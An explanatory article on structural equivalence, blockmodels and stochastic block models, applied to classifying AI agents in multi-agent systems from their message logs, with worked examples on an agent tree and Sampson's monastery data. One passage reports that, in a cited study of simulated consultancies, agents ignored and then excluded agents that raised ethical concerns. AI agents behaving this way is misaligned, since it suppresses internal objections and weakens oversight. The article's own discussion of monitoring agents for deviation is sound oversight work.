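# Grouping AI Agents by Interaction Pattern with Structural Equivalence and Blockmodels

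## What it means for two agents to have the same pattern of ties

Social network analysis studies people and organisations through the relations between them, such as who advises whom or who lends to whom. One branch of the field looks for people who have the same relations with everybody else. For example, two nurses who take orders from the same doctors and care for the same patients occupy the same position, even if they never speak to each other. Lorrain and White (1971), in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*, gave this idea its first exact definition. Sociologists and mathematicians have since loosened the definition in several ways, because real groups rarely contain two people with identical relations.

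Groups of AI agents form networks too. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can take actions and exchange messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and tracks its state. Several agents can work together, each with its own instructions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, in which managers oversaw the work, specialists each analysed one area, and interns did single tasks such as searching the web. At every turn the agents emailed others on their contact lists.

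Suppose an operator runs a system like this, or a much larger one, and wants to know which agents do the same job. The agents may come from different suppliers and their instructions may be unavailable, or the operator may doubt that the agents still follow them. Reading every message would take too long, but the operator has a log of who contacted whom, and the methods of social network analysis need nothing else. Whether these methods give a useful answer for agents is an open question that depends partly on what "the same pattern of ties" means.

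### From a message log to a network

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records agents leave. A log may contain calls to models and tools, inputs and results, times and costs, and permissions. To map a network of agents, the operator needs the messages between them, the handoffs of delegated work and any exchanges over a shared protocol. A log of tool calls alone contains no ties between agents. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the message record as a stream of entries, each with a time, sender, receiver and content.

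To turn this stream into a network, we treat each agent as a node and each pair of sender and receiver as a directed tie from sender to receiver. A square table called the adjacency matrix records these ties, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agent *i* has a tie to agent *j*, and a 0 otherwise. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among agents, uses this format and stores each agent's role and tools separately from the matrix.

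Hanneman and Riddle, in *Network positions and social roles*, a chapter of an online textbook, explain equivalence with a nine-node tree from Wasserman and Faust, which they present as a chain of hamburger restaurants. The same tree can describe agents. An orchestrator, A, delegates tasks to three leads, B, C and D. Lead B delegates to workers E and F, lead C to worker G, and lead D to workers H and I. The matrix for "delegates to" is as follows.

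| From / to | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E, F, G, H, I (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before building a matrix, the operator has to decide how many messages make a tie, over what period, and which messages belong to the same relation. When a lead hands out a task and the worker returns a result, the operator can record two relations, "delegates to" and "reports to", each with its own matrix, or a single relation, "sends messages to". The choice of relations matters a good deal, as the tree will show, and Hanneman and Riddle say that no method can make it for the analyst. In their example, professors and students follow many of the same rules, but the university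 pays professors and charges students.

Lorrain and White add that the set of people and relations should be reasonably bounded and complete, since an arbitrary slice of a larger system can distort the pattern. An operator has such a slice if it logs only its own agents but those agents also deal with outside ones.

Sometimes the log doesn't record the ties. In a shared message pool, agents post to a common space that other agents read, so an entry may have a sender but no definite receiver. If the operator records a tie from every poster to every possible reader, then in a group where everyone posts, all agents have the same pattern of ties. Liu and colleagues tested how well software could classify the general shape of communication in a trace as a layered chain, a central hub, decentralised peers or a shared pool. The software was right for 93.8% of 851 traces from three existing frameworks.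 However, each framework had only one shape, so the software could have inferred the shape from signs of the framework. On 408 traces from a single code base, which removed that clue, accuracy fell to 76.5% overall and 56.9% for shared pools. The software only had to assign one label to a whole system, whereas the classes below depend on individual ties, which are harder to recover.

Ties can be misinterpreted even when the log is complete. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs do not always provide sufficient evidence, and that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. For example, two entries may both look like handoffs when one transfers a task and the other only forwards a copy for information.

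### Position, community and assigned role

A position is a class of nodes that have the same pattern of ties, by the analyst's chosen definition of "same". A position's role is the pattern of ties that links it to the other positions. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, but it helps to keep them separate. In the tree, "worker" is a position, and its role is to take tasks from a lead and delegate to nobody.

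The most common way to divide a network is by community, which gives quite different groups from dividing it by pattern of ties. *On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks* (2019) defines a community as a set of nodes with more connections inside the set than outside, and contrasts this with nodes that have similar structural properties however far apart they are. In the tree, lead B and its workers E and F form a community, with two ties among themselves and one to the rest. E and F have identical patterns of ties, although they have no tie to each other. A community method would help an operator find teams, but not agents that do the same job in different teams. It would also group a lead with its workers, although their jobs differ.

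An assigned role is the function that a designer writes into an agent's instructions, such as "reviewer" or "cost analyst". It may not match the agent's position. The designer of the tree might have told E to write code and F to review it, but if both take tasks only from B, they occupy the same position. Hanneman and Riddle consider this central to the approach. They argue that a category such as "husband" or "worker" is defined by regular relations with members of other categories (a wife, an employer), not by attributes of the individual.

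Some researchers doubt that agents have lasting roles of either kind. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that a role for an agent built on a language model is "a computational function activated by task context", since the agent can switch from architect to analyst without the retraining a person would need. If that is right, a log that covers many tasks may mix several patterns of ties for the same agent. The operator would need to divide the log by task before looking for positions, or accept that an agent's class describes only its average pattern over the period.

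### Structural equivalence: the same ties to the same agents

Write out(*u*) for the set of agents to which agent *u* has a tie, and in(*u*) for the set of agents that have a tie to *u*. Agents *u* and *v* are structurally equivalent if

out(*u*) = out(*v*) and in(*u*) = in(*v*).

If there are several relations, both equations must hold for each one. In the matrix, the two agents have identical rows and identical columns.

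Workers E and F meet the condition because neither delegates to anyone and both receive tasks only from B. H and I meet it too, with D as their lead. G forms its own class because no other agent takes tasks from C. A, B, C and D each have a unique row. The seven classes are therefore {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E, F}, {G} and {H, I}.

The equations cause a problem for agents that cooperate. If E and F start to message each other, F belongs to out(E), so the equations require F to belong to out(F), which means that F must send messages to itself. Lerner's *Role Assignments*, a 2005 survey of the mathematics, gives a relaxed version in which two nodes are equivalent if swapping them, with all others left in place, does not change the network. E and F remain equivalent under this version, which is surely what an operator would want.

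In the tree, E and H both take tasks from a lead and delegate to nobody, but structural equivalence puts them in different classes because their leads are different agents. Lerner shows that this limit is general, because two structurally equivalent nodes are at most two steps apart unless they have no ties. The rule therefore can never match agents from separate parts of a large system.

### Automorphic equivalence: the same place in the unlabelled network

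If the tree were drawn without letters, a reader could pick out the orchestrator but could not tell which of the two leads with two workers was B and which was D. Automorphic equivalence makes this precise. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping φ from the set of agents to itself such that *u* has a tie to *v* exactly when φ(*u*) has a tie to φ(*v*). Two agents are automorphically equivalent if some automorphism maps one to the other.

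Exchanging B with D, E with H, and F with I in the tree, while leaving A, C and G where they are, preserves every tie. For example, the tie from B to E becomes the tie from D to H. So B and D are equivalent, and E, F, H and I are all equivalent to one another. C is not equivalent to B and D, because a relabelling preserves the number of ties and C has only one worker. G is not equivalent to the other workers, because its lead is C. The five classes are {A}, {B, D}, {C}, {E, F, H, I} and {G}.

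Hanneman and Riddle remark that researchers have rarely used this version in substantive work. Lerner says this is probably because the classes seem hard to compute in general and irregular networks have hardly any symmetry. It might suit agent systems better than human groups, since a designer can create ten identical teams from one template. That is a guess, and it would hold only while the teams kept to the template.

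### Regular equivalence: ties to the same classes of agents

An operator would probably say that C is a lead like B and D, and that it happens to have one worker fewer. Regular equivalence captures this. Let *r* assign a class to every agent, and let *r*(out(*u*)) be the set of classes found among the agents to which *u* has ties. The assignment is regular if, whenever *r*(*u*) = *r*(*v*),

*r*(out(*u*)) = *r*(out(*v*)) and *r*(in(*u*)) = *r*(in(*v*)).

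These are equations between sets of classes, so neither the identity of the contacts nor their number matters. Only their classes do.

An agent's class depends on the classes of its contacts, which depend on its own, so the definition has to be tested on a whole division of the agents into classes at once. Many divisions may satisfy it, and the one that puts every agent in its own class always does. Lerner proves that exactly one of these divisions is the coarsest, meaning it has the largest classes, and describes how to find it. The method starts with every agent in one class, splits any class in which two members have ties to, or from, different sets of classes, and repeats until nothing splits.

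One round is enough for the tree. A delegates tasks but receives none, B, C and D do both, and E, F, G, H and I only receive them. That gives the classes {A}, {B, C, D} and {E, F, G, H, I}. Every lead receives tasks from A's class and delegates to the workers' class, and every worker receives tasks from the leads' class, so the classes don't split further.

These distinctions depend on the direction of the ties. Suppose the operator merges delegation and reporting into "sends messages to", and every worker and lead replies to whoever gave it a task. Every tie then runs both ways, and each of the nine agents both sends and receives messages. By a theorem in Lerner's chapter, a single class containing all nine is then regular, so the coarsest regular division doesn't distinguish between any of the agents. Keeping "delegates to" and "reports to" as separate relations restores the three classes.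 This matters in practice because most requests between agents get a reply.

### Why each rule gives coarser classes

Each looser rule keeps the classes of the stricter one intact and merges some of them. If E and F have the same ties to the same agents, swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so the swap is an automorphism. Structural equivalence therefore implies automorphic equivalence. If an automorphism sends B to D, it also sends B's contacts onto D's contacts, and each contact goes to an agent in its own automorphic class. B and D therefore have ties to the same classes and to the same number of agents in each. Regular equivalence requires ties to the same classes but not to the same number of agents, so automorphic equivalence implies it.

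| Rule | Classes in the tree | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E, F}, {G}, {H, I} | 7 |
| Automorphic | {A}, {B, D}, {C}, {E, F, H, I}, {G} | 5 |
| Regular (coarsest) | {A}, {B, C, D}, {E, F, G, H, I} | 3 |

Larger classes give a shorter summary but lose detail. Lerner defines a role graph as a small network with one node for each class and a tie between two classes whenever some member of one has a tie to some member of the other. For the regular classes, the role graph is a chain from orchestrator to leads to workers. This chain is correct, but it doesn't show that B never delegates to G. Structural equivalence avoids this loss because a tie between two classes means that every member of one has a tie to every member of the other. The operator could therefore rebuild the original network from the role graph and a list of each class's members.

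The class counts also depend partly on how tidy the tree is. Suppose that E sends one task directly to G. E and F now differ, so there are eight structural classes. An automorphism can still exchange only H and I, so there are eight automorphic classes as well. The coarsest regular division also goes from three classes to eight. E now both receives and delegates tasks, which separates B from the other leads, which in turn separates F from the other workers, and so on until only H and I remain together. After this one extra message, the two looser rules group no more agents than structural equivalence does. Real logs contain many such messages, so analysts generally look for approximate equivalence, either through blockmodels that allow exceptions or through stochastic equivalence, which compares the probabilities of ties.

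### What an operator could do with the classes

Computer networks offer a precedent. In *Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns*, Tan, Poletto and colleagues (2003) grouped the machines in two companies, one with 110 machines and one with 3,638, by which other machines they communicated with. Their main assumption is that machines with the same job have similar connections, and they acknowledge that the method will do poorly where this is false. Every use of positions for AI agents depends on the same assumption, with much less evidence for it, so the uses below are proposals to test.

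The most modest purpose is to summarise a large system. Tan and colleagues reduced the number of units that an administrator had to think about by one or two orders of magnitude. Regular classes suit this purpose best, since with a hundred teams the tree would still reduce to orchestrator, leads and workers. Tan and colleagues give the example of a typical technology company, where each test machine may serve a single engineer. Two test machines can therefore do the same job but have very different contacts. To group them correctly, a method has to consider the likely roles of their contacts instead of comparing the lists directly.

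A more ambitious use is to watch for an agent that leaves its class. *RegRole* (2026), a paper on networks that change over time, lists detecting nodes that deviate from their past role as one application of such methods. In the system of Tan and colleagues, an engineering machine that suddenly opened connections to the sales database might trigger an alarm. But ties can change for reasons that have little to do with the agent. If an operator replaces lead B with two new leads, the ties of E and F change while their work stays the same. Shen and colleagues observed a more troubling case in their consultancy, where the other agents ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns and then left those agents out of later emails. An alarm based on ties might well have flagged the agents that objected.

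Positions might also help an operator find a substitute for an agent that fails. Lorrain and White call structurally equivalent individuals "substitutable", and F looks like the natural replacement for E because it already takes tasks from B. H has the same place in the tree but is a weaker candidate, because someone would have to connect it to B first. In either case, the ties show only that the replacement would have the right contacts. The matrix doesn't record whether F lacks a tool that E has or runs on a weaker base model (the language model underneath the agent).

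Finally, an operator could set limits for a whole class, such as which tools its members may call or how much they may spend. Tan and colleagues let administrators attach policies to groups of machines in this way. In their results, four engineers' machines ended up in the same group as the sales machines because they used the sales staff's mail server and hardly touched the source code store. The researchers thought the owners were probably engineering managers who no longer wrote code. If so, the grouping described their work better than the label "engineering" did, but a policy written for sales staff could still have been wrong for them. The choice of rule also matters, because a spending limit for the regular class of leads would give C, with one worker, the same amount as B, with two.

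## Monks in a monastery: how a blockmodel is built

One extra message from worker E to worker G broke up the classes of the tree. Blockmodels can handle such irregularities because they describe the ties between whole classes and allow gaps and exceptions. *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. I. Blockmodels of Roles and Positions* (White, Boorman and Breiger, 1976) demonstrated the method on five groups of people, the best known being trainee monks in an American monastery.

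The sociologist Frank Sampson collected the data during a year-long study of the monastery, where he lived for much of that time. Towards the end of his stay a conflict broke out, and most of the trainees left or were expelled. The network covers the 18 trainees and omits the few senior monks who ran the house. Sampson asked each trainee for a first, second and third choice on four positive relations (liking, esteem, influence and praise) and four negative counterparts (antagonism, disesteem, negative influence and blame). This gives eight tables of 18 rows and 18 columns, in which 3 stands for a first choice, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for no choice. The choices analysed below describe the period shortly before the break-up.

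### From eight tables to three classes

White and colleagues divided the monks with a procedure called CONCOR, short for "convergence of iterated correlations". It first stacks the eight tables on top of one another, which gives a single table of 144 rows and 18 columns. Column *i* lists all the choices that monk *i* received, from every other monk and on every relation. CONCOR then compares each pair of columns with the ordinary correlation coefficient,

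r(*i*, *j*) = Σ(x_ki − x̄_i)(x_kj − x̄_j) / √[Σ(x_ki − x̄_i)² · Σ(x_kj − x̄_j)²],

where x_ki is the entry in row *k* of column *i*, x̄_i is the mean of that column, and the sums run over all 144 rows. Two monks have a correlation near 1 if the same people like, esteem and blame them to the same degree.

An analyst could pass these correlations to any standard clustering program. CONCOR instead correlates the columns of the correlation table with one another, then repeats this step on each new table. The entries move towards +1 or −1 until the monks fall into two groups, with +1 inside each group and −1 between them. To split a group again, the analyst returns to the stacked table, keeps only that group's columns and repeats the procedure.

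In the tree of agents, workers E and F have identical columns in the "delegates to" table, so their correlation is 1. E and H have a correlation of −0.125 because they take tasks from different leads. CONCOR therefore detects approximate structural equivalence, and would not identify E and H as having the same role in different teams. Leads B and D have a correlation of 1 although they delegate to different workers, because the columns record only the tasks they receive. If the analyst also stacks each table turned on its side, to include the ties sent, the correlation between B and D falls to 0.2.

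Orchestrator A receives no tasks, so its column doesn't vary and its correlation with any other column is undefined. White and colleagues had this problem with two of the 16 managers in a company they studied. No one had named either manager on any relation, so they had to place the two arbitrarily.

In the monastery, two splits produced three classes: monks 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11; monks 1, 2, 7, 12, 14, 15 and 16; and monks 3, 13, 17 and 18. Sampson had described two hostile factions, the Loyal Opposition and the Young Turks, along with three Outcasts and three waverers. The second class is exactly his Young Turks. The first contains all five of his Loyal Opposition plus waverers 8 and 10, and the third contains the Outcasts plus waverer 13. CONCOR has to put each waverer in a single class, whereas some later statistical models allow mixed membership.

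White and colleagues also tried five classes, dividing each faction into a core and its hangers-on. The Young Turks split into the same leaders and followers that Sampson had named. In the other faction, monk 5, whom Sampson considered a leader, fell among the hangers-on. Hints in Sampson's text had suggested this finer division, so its agreement with his account is weaker evidence than the agreement of the three classes.

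### From densities to an image matrix

The next step is to reorder the rows and columns of each table so that members of the same class are adjacent. This divides each table into nine rectangles, or blocks, one for each ordered pair of classes. The density of a block is the sum of its entries divided by the number of cells, leaving out the diagonal. *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. II. Role Structures* (Boorman and White, 1976) reports these densities for praise. The entries within the Loyal Opposition's class add up to 23 over 42 ordered pairs, a density of 0.548. The block from that class to the Young Turks contains a single third choice in 49 cells, a density of 0.020.

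An image matrix replaces each block with a 1 or a 0. Boorman and White wrote 1 for densities above 0.1, a convenient cutoff because no density lay between 0.05 and 0.1. The image matrices for praise and blame are below, with each class named after its main faction.

| From | Praises | Blames |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal Opposition | Loyal Opposition | Young Turks, Outcasts |
| Young Turks | Young Turks | Loyal Opposition, Outcasts |
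| Outcasts | all three classes | all three classes |

Other relations add information that a single network would miss. The classes form a hierarchy of esteem, with the Loyal Opposition at the top. The Loyal Opposition esteems only itself, the Young Turks esteem themselves and the Loyal Opposition, and the Outcasts esteem everyone. The Young Turks, however, rank highest on influence. White and colleagues regard this difference between esteem and influence as an addition to Sampson's account.

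White and colleagues argue that the empty blocks, which they call zeroblocks, carry most of the information. A block with a 1 in the image is rarely full, and here it can't be, because seven monks with three choices each can fill at most 21 of the 49 cells between two classes of seven. An observer may also miss brief contacts, people may hide some of their ties, and nobody has time to keep up every possible tie. An analyst can therefore learn very little from a single gap in an active block.

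Forty-nine gaps together are less likely to be an accident. If seven monks each picked two of the other 17 at random, the chance that none of them picked any of seven particular monks would be about 0.0004. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because CONCOR chose the classes using the same data and could have found an empty block elsewhere. But the classes have to produce empty blocks on several relations at once, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

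### The break-up as a test

One week after the period the data cover, the senior monks expelled four trainees. Others then left voluntarily, and only six of the 18 remained.

| Class | Expelled | Left | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal Opposition | none | 8, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 |
| Young Turks | 2 | 1, 7, 14, 15, 16 | 12 |
| Outcasts | 3, 17, 18 | 13 | none |

The order of departure also fits the five classes. Monk 1 left almost immediately after monk 2, and both belonged to the core of the Young Turks. The next four to leave made up the whole class of their followers. White and colleagues admit that neither they nor Sampson can explain why monk 12, the third member of the core, stayed.

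Sampson's own labels fit slightly better, however. All five of his Loyal Opposition stayed and all three of his waverers left, whereas the blockmodel put two of those waverers in the class that mostly stayed. But he had observed the monks for a year and wrote his account after the events. The four expulsions also make the comparison harder to interpret, because senior monks outside the network decided them. The break-up shows that the classes were more than an artefact of the correlations, but not that ties alone reveal as much as a good observer can.

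### Stating the ideal pattern in advance

*Regular blockmodels of multiway, multimode matrices* (Borgatti and Everett, 1992) objects that blockmodels of this kind are poorly suited to finding social roles, because structural equivalence puts two doctors with different patients in different groups. This objection matters less for 18 monks who all know one another than for a system with many separate teams of agents.

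Patrick Doreian, Vladimir Batagelj and Anuška Ferligoj introduced a more flexible method, generalised blockmodelling, in 1994. The analyst lists the block types to allow. A null block has no ties, a complete block has every possible tie, and a regular block has at least one tie in each row and each column. Allowing only null and complete blocks corresponds to structural equivalence, and allowing only null and regular blocks corresponds to regular equivalence. The analyst can also specify where a type must appear, for example by requiring that workers never delegate to leads.

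The method then scores a division of the nodes by its departures from the ideal:

P = Σ over pairs of classes (*a*, *b*) of the smallest d(X_ab, *t*) among the permitted types *t*,

where X_ab is the block of ties from class *a* to class *b*, and d counts the errors if that block is supposed to be of type *t*. In a null block every tie is an error, and in a complete block every missing tie is one. A regular block incurs a penalty for empty rows and columns. A search program starts from a random division, moves one node or swaps two, keeps changes that lower P, and repeats this from many starting points.

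The tree with the stray message from E to G shows the benefit. If the analyst asks for three classes and permits null and regular blocks, the division into orchestrator, leads and workers scores 1, for the stray message. No three-class division can score lower, because a score of 0 would require exact regular equivalence, which now needs at least eight classes. If only null and complete blocks are permitted, the same division scores 6. The block from leads to workers has only 5 ties in 15 cells, so the method treats it as null with five errors, and the image wrongly shows leads who delegate to nobody.

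### Equal numbers of ties, within a tolerance

Regular equivalence does not depend on how many ties an agent has to each class, but an equitable partition requires any two members of the same class to have the same number of ties to every class. *The evolution of roles* (Müller and Brandes, 2022) calls this exact equivalence. In the original tree, exact equivalence gives the same five classes as automorphic equivalence.

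Scholkemper and Schaub, in *An Optimization-based Approach To Node Role Discovery in Networks*, describe the standard way to find the coarsest equitable partition. It is the splitting procedure for regular equivalence, except that it compares numbers of ties. On almost all random networks the splitting continues until every node is alone, and small errors in the data have much the same effect. They therefore fix the number of classes and look for the division that minimises

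‖AH − HD⁻¹HᵀAH‖,

where A is the adjacency matrix, H records which node belongs to which class, and D holds the class sizes on its diagonal. Row *i* of AH lists node *i*'s number of ties to each class, and the second term replaces these numbers with the averages for its class. The whole expression thus measures how far nodes differ from the average member of their class.

Another option is to set a tolerance, as in *RAwR* (Porcedda, Squillace and colleagues, 2026), which lets the counts of two members differ by at most ε for each class. If we count tasks sent and received separately, ε = 1 restores the classes of orchestrator, leads and workers in the tree, even with the stray message. In the original tree, however, the same tolerance also permits a division that puts lead C among the workers, because the workers delegate no tasks and C delegates only one, even though delegating that task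 is C's whole job.

Müller and Brandes build the tolerance into the comparison of two nodes. Their error-tolerant equivalence matches the contacts of one node with equivalent contacts of the other and allows one mismatch. They tried it on 14 political actors in a US Midwestern county. Earlier researchers had divided these actors into two camps and an unaffiliated pair. Exact equivalence broke these groups up almost completely. The tolerant version produced five classes, keeping one camp whole and splitting the other into a connected core and a periphery.

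The differences this rule tolerates can add up, because an equivalence has to be transitive. If A matches G and G matches N, then A and N belong in the same group. In the political network, A and N differ in two contacts, one more than the rule allows, but they are grouped together because each differs from G in only one. In a large system, a long chain of such matches could group agents whose ties have little in common.

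### The superior of my superior

Once an analyst has an image matrix for each relation, it is possible to combine relations. Boorman and White define the compound of relations S and T by

(S∘T)(*i*, *j*) = 1 if, for some class *k*, S(*i*, *k*) = 1 and T(*k*, *j*) = 1.

Let R be "reports to" in the tree, where workers report to leads and leads report to the orchestrator. R∘R, "the superior of my superior", then has a single tie, from workers to the orchestrator, and is a new relation because no worker reports to the orchestrator directly. R∘R∘R is empty because nobody has three levels above them. If workers also sent copies of their reports to the orchestrator, R∘R would contain no tie that R lacked. Comparing R∘R with R therefore distinguishes a strict chain of command from one in which reports skip a level.

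Boorman and White call the full set of compounds, together with the rules about which of them are equal, a role structure. In the monastery, praise followed by blame gives the same matrix as blame, meaning that each class blames exactly the classes blamed by those it praises. Blame followed by praise connects every class to every class, so it is uninformative. Equations like these don't refer to particular classes, so an analyst can use them to compare groups of different sizes. The esteem and influence networks, each paired with its negative counterpart, have the same role structure, although different factions are at the top.

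### Objections to the choices an analyst makes

A common complaint about CONCOR is that it doesn't optimise any stated criterion. It always splits a group in two, even if the group has three natural parts or none, and its output doesn't include a measure of how good the split is. As a partial remedy, Borgatti and Everett suggest calculating the average variance within blocks, which works for a division found by any method and is zero for a perfect structural blockmodel.

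White and colleagues checked their results with a second program, BLOCKER, which takes a proposed set of image matrices and finds every assignment of people to classes that satisfies it. For the monastery it found only one, identical to CONCOR's. The check is partly circular because the image matrices came from CONCOR's classes. Their study of 14 men in a factory's wiring room is more convincing because they worked out the image matrices mainly from the original observers' account, and CONCOR's classes then followed the same boundaries.

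Results also depend on thresholds and coding. When White and colleagues raised the cutoff to half the average density, the image for liking became identical to the one for esteem. An earlier analysis, which merged positive and negative choices before running CONCOR, put monk 13 with the Loyal Opposition instead of the Outcasts. But the broad pattern largely held when Boorman and White varied the cutoff for esteem and disesteem. They found similar role structures at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a marked change only at 1. This gives an operator more reason to trust the relations between classes than the placement of any particular agent.

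The number of classes is harder to justify. White and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst's knowledge of the group. Generalised blockmodelling doesn't determine the number either, since a division with one node per class always gets a perfect score of zero. Its search is also slow, so analysts have mostly used it on networks of fewer than 100 nodes.

### What the method takes for granted

Each row of the table must refer to the same individual throughout. White and colleagues expected their models to work poorly for insects because insects seem to have little individuality. The models may also work poorly for AI agents, since an operator can run several copies under one name or replace an agent's base model overnight.

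The method also assumes that all ties of one type mean the same thing. The monks answered separate questions about liking and blame, whereas a message log may mix orders, answers and forwarded copies. In the company of 16 managers, friendship, agreement on policy and discomfort each left some blocks empty, but the question about whom the managers had most dealings with left none. Everybody dealt mainly with the president's class. Messages between agents resemble dealings more than friendship, so a small system in which everyone is in contact may have no empty blocks. Contact can still be informative in looser groups. Among 28 biomedical researchers, many of whom had never heard of one another, mutual contact left 8 of 16 blocks empty.

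Records need to be reasonably complete, especially where the analyst sees no ties. In the same company, managers sceptical of research had repeatedly clashed with the sales managers but reported no discomfort with them. White and colleagues suspect that the sceptics were unwilling to name them. This left an empty block between two groups known to be in conflict. Missing logs between two groups of agents would also produce an empty block, even if the groups had interacted.

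Finally, the structure has to last for as long as the analyst collects ties, although individual ties may change. Sampson's evidence on this is weak because the monks recalled their earlier choices at the end of the study. White and colleagues found better evidence in a house of 17 students who ranked one another nearly every week. They compared the leading class's friendship choices in earlier weeks with its choices in the final week. In the first five weeks, 60% of the choices that differed went to students outside the class, the share expected by chance. In the later weeks the figure was 34%, so students still changed friends, but mostly within their class. Neither CONCOR nor BLOCKER found clear classes in the first two weeks, which suggests that an operator should analyse the start-up period of a new system separately.

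## A karate club and political blogs: the stochastic block model

Boorman and White treated nearly empty blocks in the monastery as empty, but they had no rule for how many stray ties to expect by chance. Without a clear gap in the densities, an analyst can't tell whether a sparse block is empty apart from noise or shows a weak but real connection between two classes.

Analysts can also find blocks in a network that has no classes. Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, generated a network of 5,000 nodes in which every pair had the same chance of a tie and each node had about three ties. Two different orderings of its adjacency matrix each showed clear blocks. These patterns were really in the matrix, but they arose by chance, and a second network generated the same way would have had different ones.

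Holland, Laskey and Leinhardt (1983), in *Stochastic Blockmodels*, complained that existing blockmodels had no explicit account of this variability and no formal test of fit. To address this, they described the ties between two classes by a probability instead of a 1 or a 0.

### Classes and probabilities

In a stochastic block model (SBM), every node belongs to one class, and the probability of a tie from node *i* to node *j* depends only on their classes. If *i* is in class *r* and *j* is in class *s*, the probability is π_rs. The ordinary blockmodel is the special case in which every π_rs is 0 or 1. Researchers can also use the model to generate networks, as *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) did to connect simulated agents.

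One of the model's two assumptions is that nodes in the same class are exchangeable, so swapping two of them does not change the probability of any event in the network. Holland and colleagues call such nodes stochastically equivalent. Two workers who each have a one-in-three chance of receiving a task from any lead are stochastically equivalent, even if no lead in the log sent tasks to both.

The other assumption is that ties are independent once the classes are known. If an analyst knows that B is a lead and E is a worker, learning that B delegated to F should not change the estimate of whether B delegated to E. Replies violate this assumption when a worker answers only the lead who gave it a task, because a tie in one direction then makes a tie in the other almost certain, whatever the classes.

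Holland and colleagues tested this on data about which monks liked each other, using the classes that White and colleagues had found. Without the classes in the model, the odds that one monk liked another were about 23 times higher if the other liked him. With the classes included, the odds were less than three times higher, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent reciprocity arose because monks in the same faction chose one another. The test was somewhat lenient, since the classes came partly from the same choices. For networks where reciprocity remains, Holland and colleagues offer a version that models the two possible ties between a pair together, with separate probabilities for a mutual tie, a tie in either direction alone, and no tie.

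The independence assumption also conflicts with the compound relations of Boorman and White, such as "the superior of my superior". A worker who reports to a lead gains an indirect tie to everyone the lead reports to, so these indirect ties tend to appear together. Holland and colleagues point out that the compound of two relations may not follow an SBM even when both relations do. An operator who wants to study chains of command should therefore fit the model to the direct ties and combine the relations between classes afterwards.

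### Why fit alone favours more classes

The likelihood of a division is the probability that the model would generate exactly the observed network. Let m_rs be the number of ties from class *r* to class *s*, and b_rs the number of ordered pairs that could have had one. The logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = Σ over *r*, *s* of [m_rs ln π_rs + (b_rs − m_rs) ln(1 − π_rs)].

The best estimate of each π_rs is the observed density, m_rs / b_rs. With these estimates, only partly filled blocks add to the loss, because the model predicts completely full or empty blocks with certainty.

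In the nine-agent tree, eight of the 72 ordered pairs have a tie. With a single class, every pair has a tie with probability 1/9, and the log-likelihood is 8 ln(1/9) + 64 ln(8/9) = −25.12. Dividing the agents into orchestrator, leads and workers leaves one partly filled block, from leads to workers, with 5 ties in 15 pairs. The log-likelihood is then 5 ln(1/3) + 10 ln(2/3) = −9.55. With the five automorphic classes, the only partly filled block runs from B and D to their four workers. It has 4 ties in 8 pairs, so the log-likelihood is 8 ln(1/2) = −5.55. The seven structural classes leave no partly filled block, so the model reproduces the tree with probability 1 and the log-likelihood is 0.

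Splitting a class can never make the best fit worse, because both halves can keep the original class's probabilities. Nine classes of one agent each also score 0. An analyst who looks only at fit will therefore end up with as many classes as the software allows and treat every stray message as a feature of the system.

The remedy in Peixoto is to count the cost of describing the classes too. The description length of a network is

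Σ = −log P(ties | classes, counts) − log P(classes, counts),

where "counts" means the number of ties from each class to each other class. The first term is the information needed to specify the ties once the classes and counts are known, and it falls as classes multiply. The second is the information needed to specify the classes and counts themselves, and it generally rises. The best division has the smallest total. This is equivalent to choosing the most probable division by Bayes' rule, with prior probabilities that favour no particular number of classes.

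The calculation, done with natural logarithms, favours a single class for the tree. The table also includes two larger trees of the same kind, in which every lead has the same number of workers.

| Tree | One class | Orchestrator, leads, workers | Structural classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leads, 5 workers in all | 25.4 | 29.2 | 38.0 |
| 10 leads, 50 workers in all | 307 | 223 | 366 |
| 3 leads, 300 workers in all | 2,037 | 642 | 517 |

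For the small tree, describing the three classes and their counts accounts for 21.2 of the total of 29.2, which is more than the classes save. Eight ties are too few to justify a hierarchy without prior knowledge of the system, even though it looks obvious in the drawing. An operator who already knows that the system has leads and workers could reasonably keep the three classes.

With ten leads, grouping agents by the three levels clearly gives the shortest description. In the third tree, however, the shortest of the three descriptions puts each lead's hundred workers in a separate class. The model tolerates noise, but it still compares agents by the particular classes they deal with, so it merges workers from different teams only when the teams are too small for separate classes to shorten the description. Stochastic equivalence therefore relaxes structural equivalence, but it cannot replace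 regular equivalence when an operator wants to match the same job across large teams.

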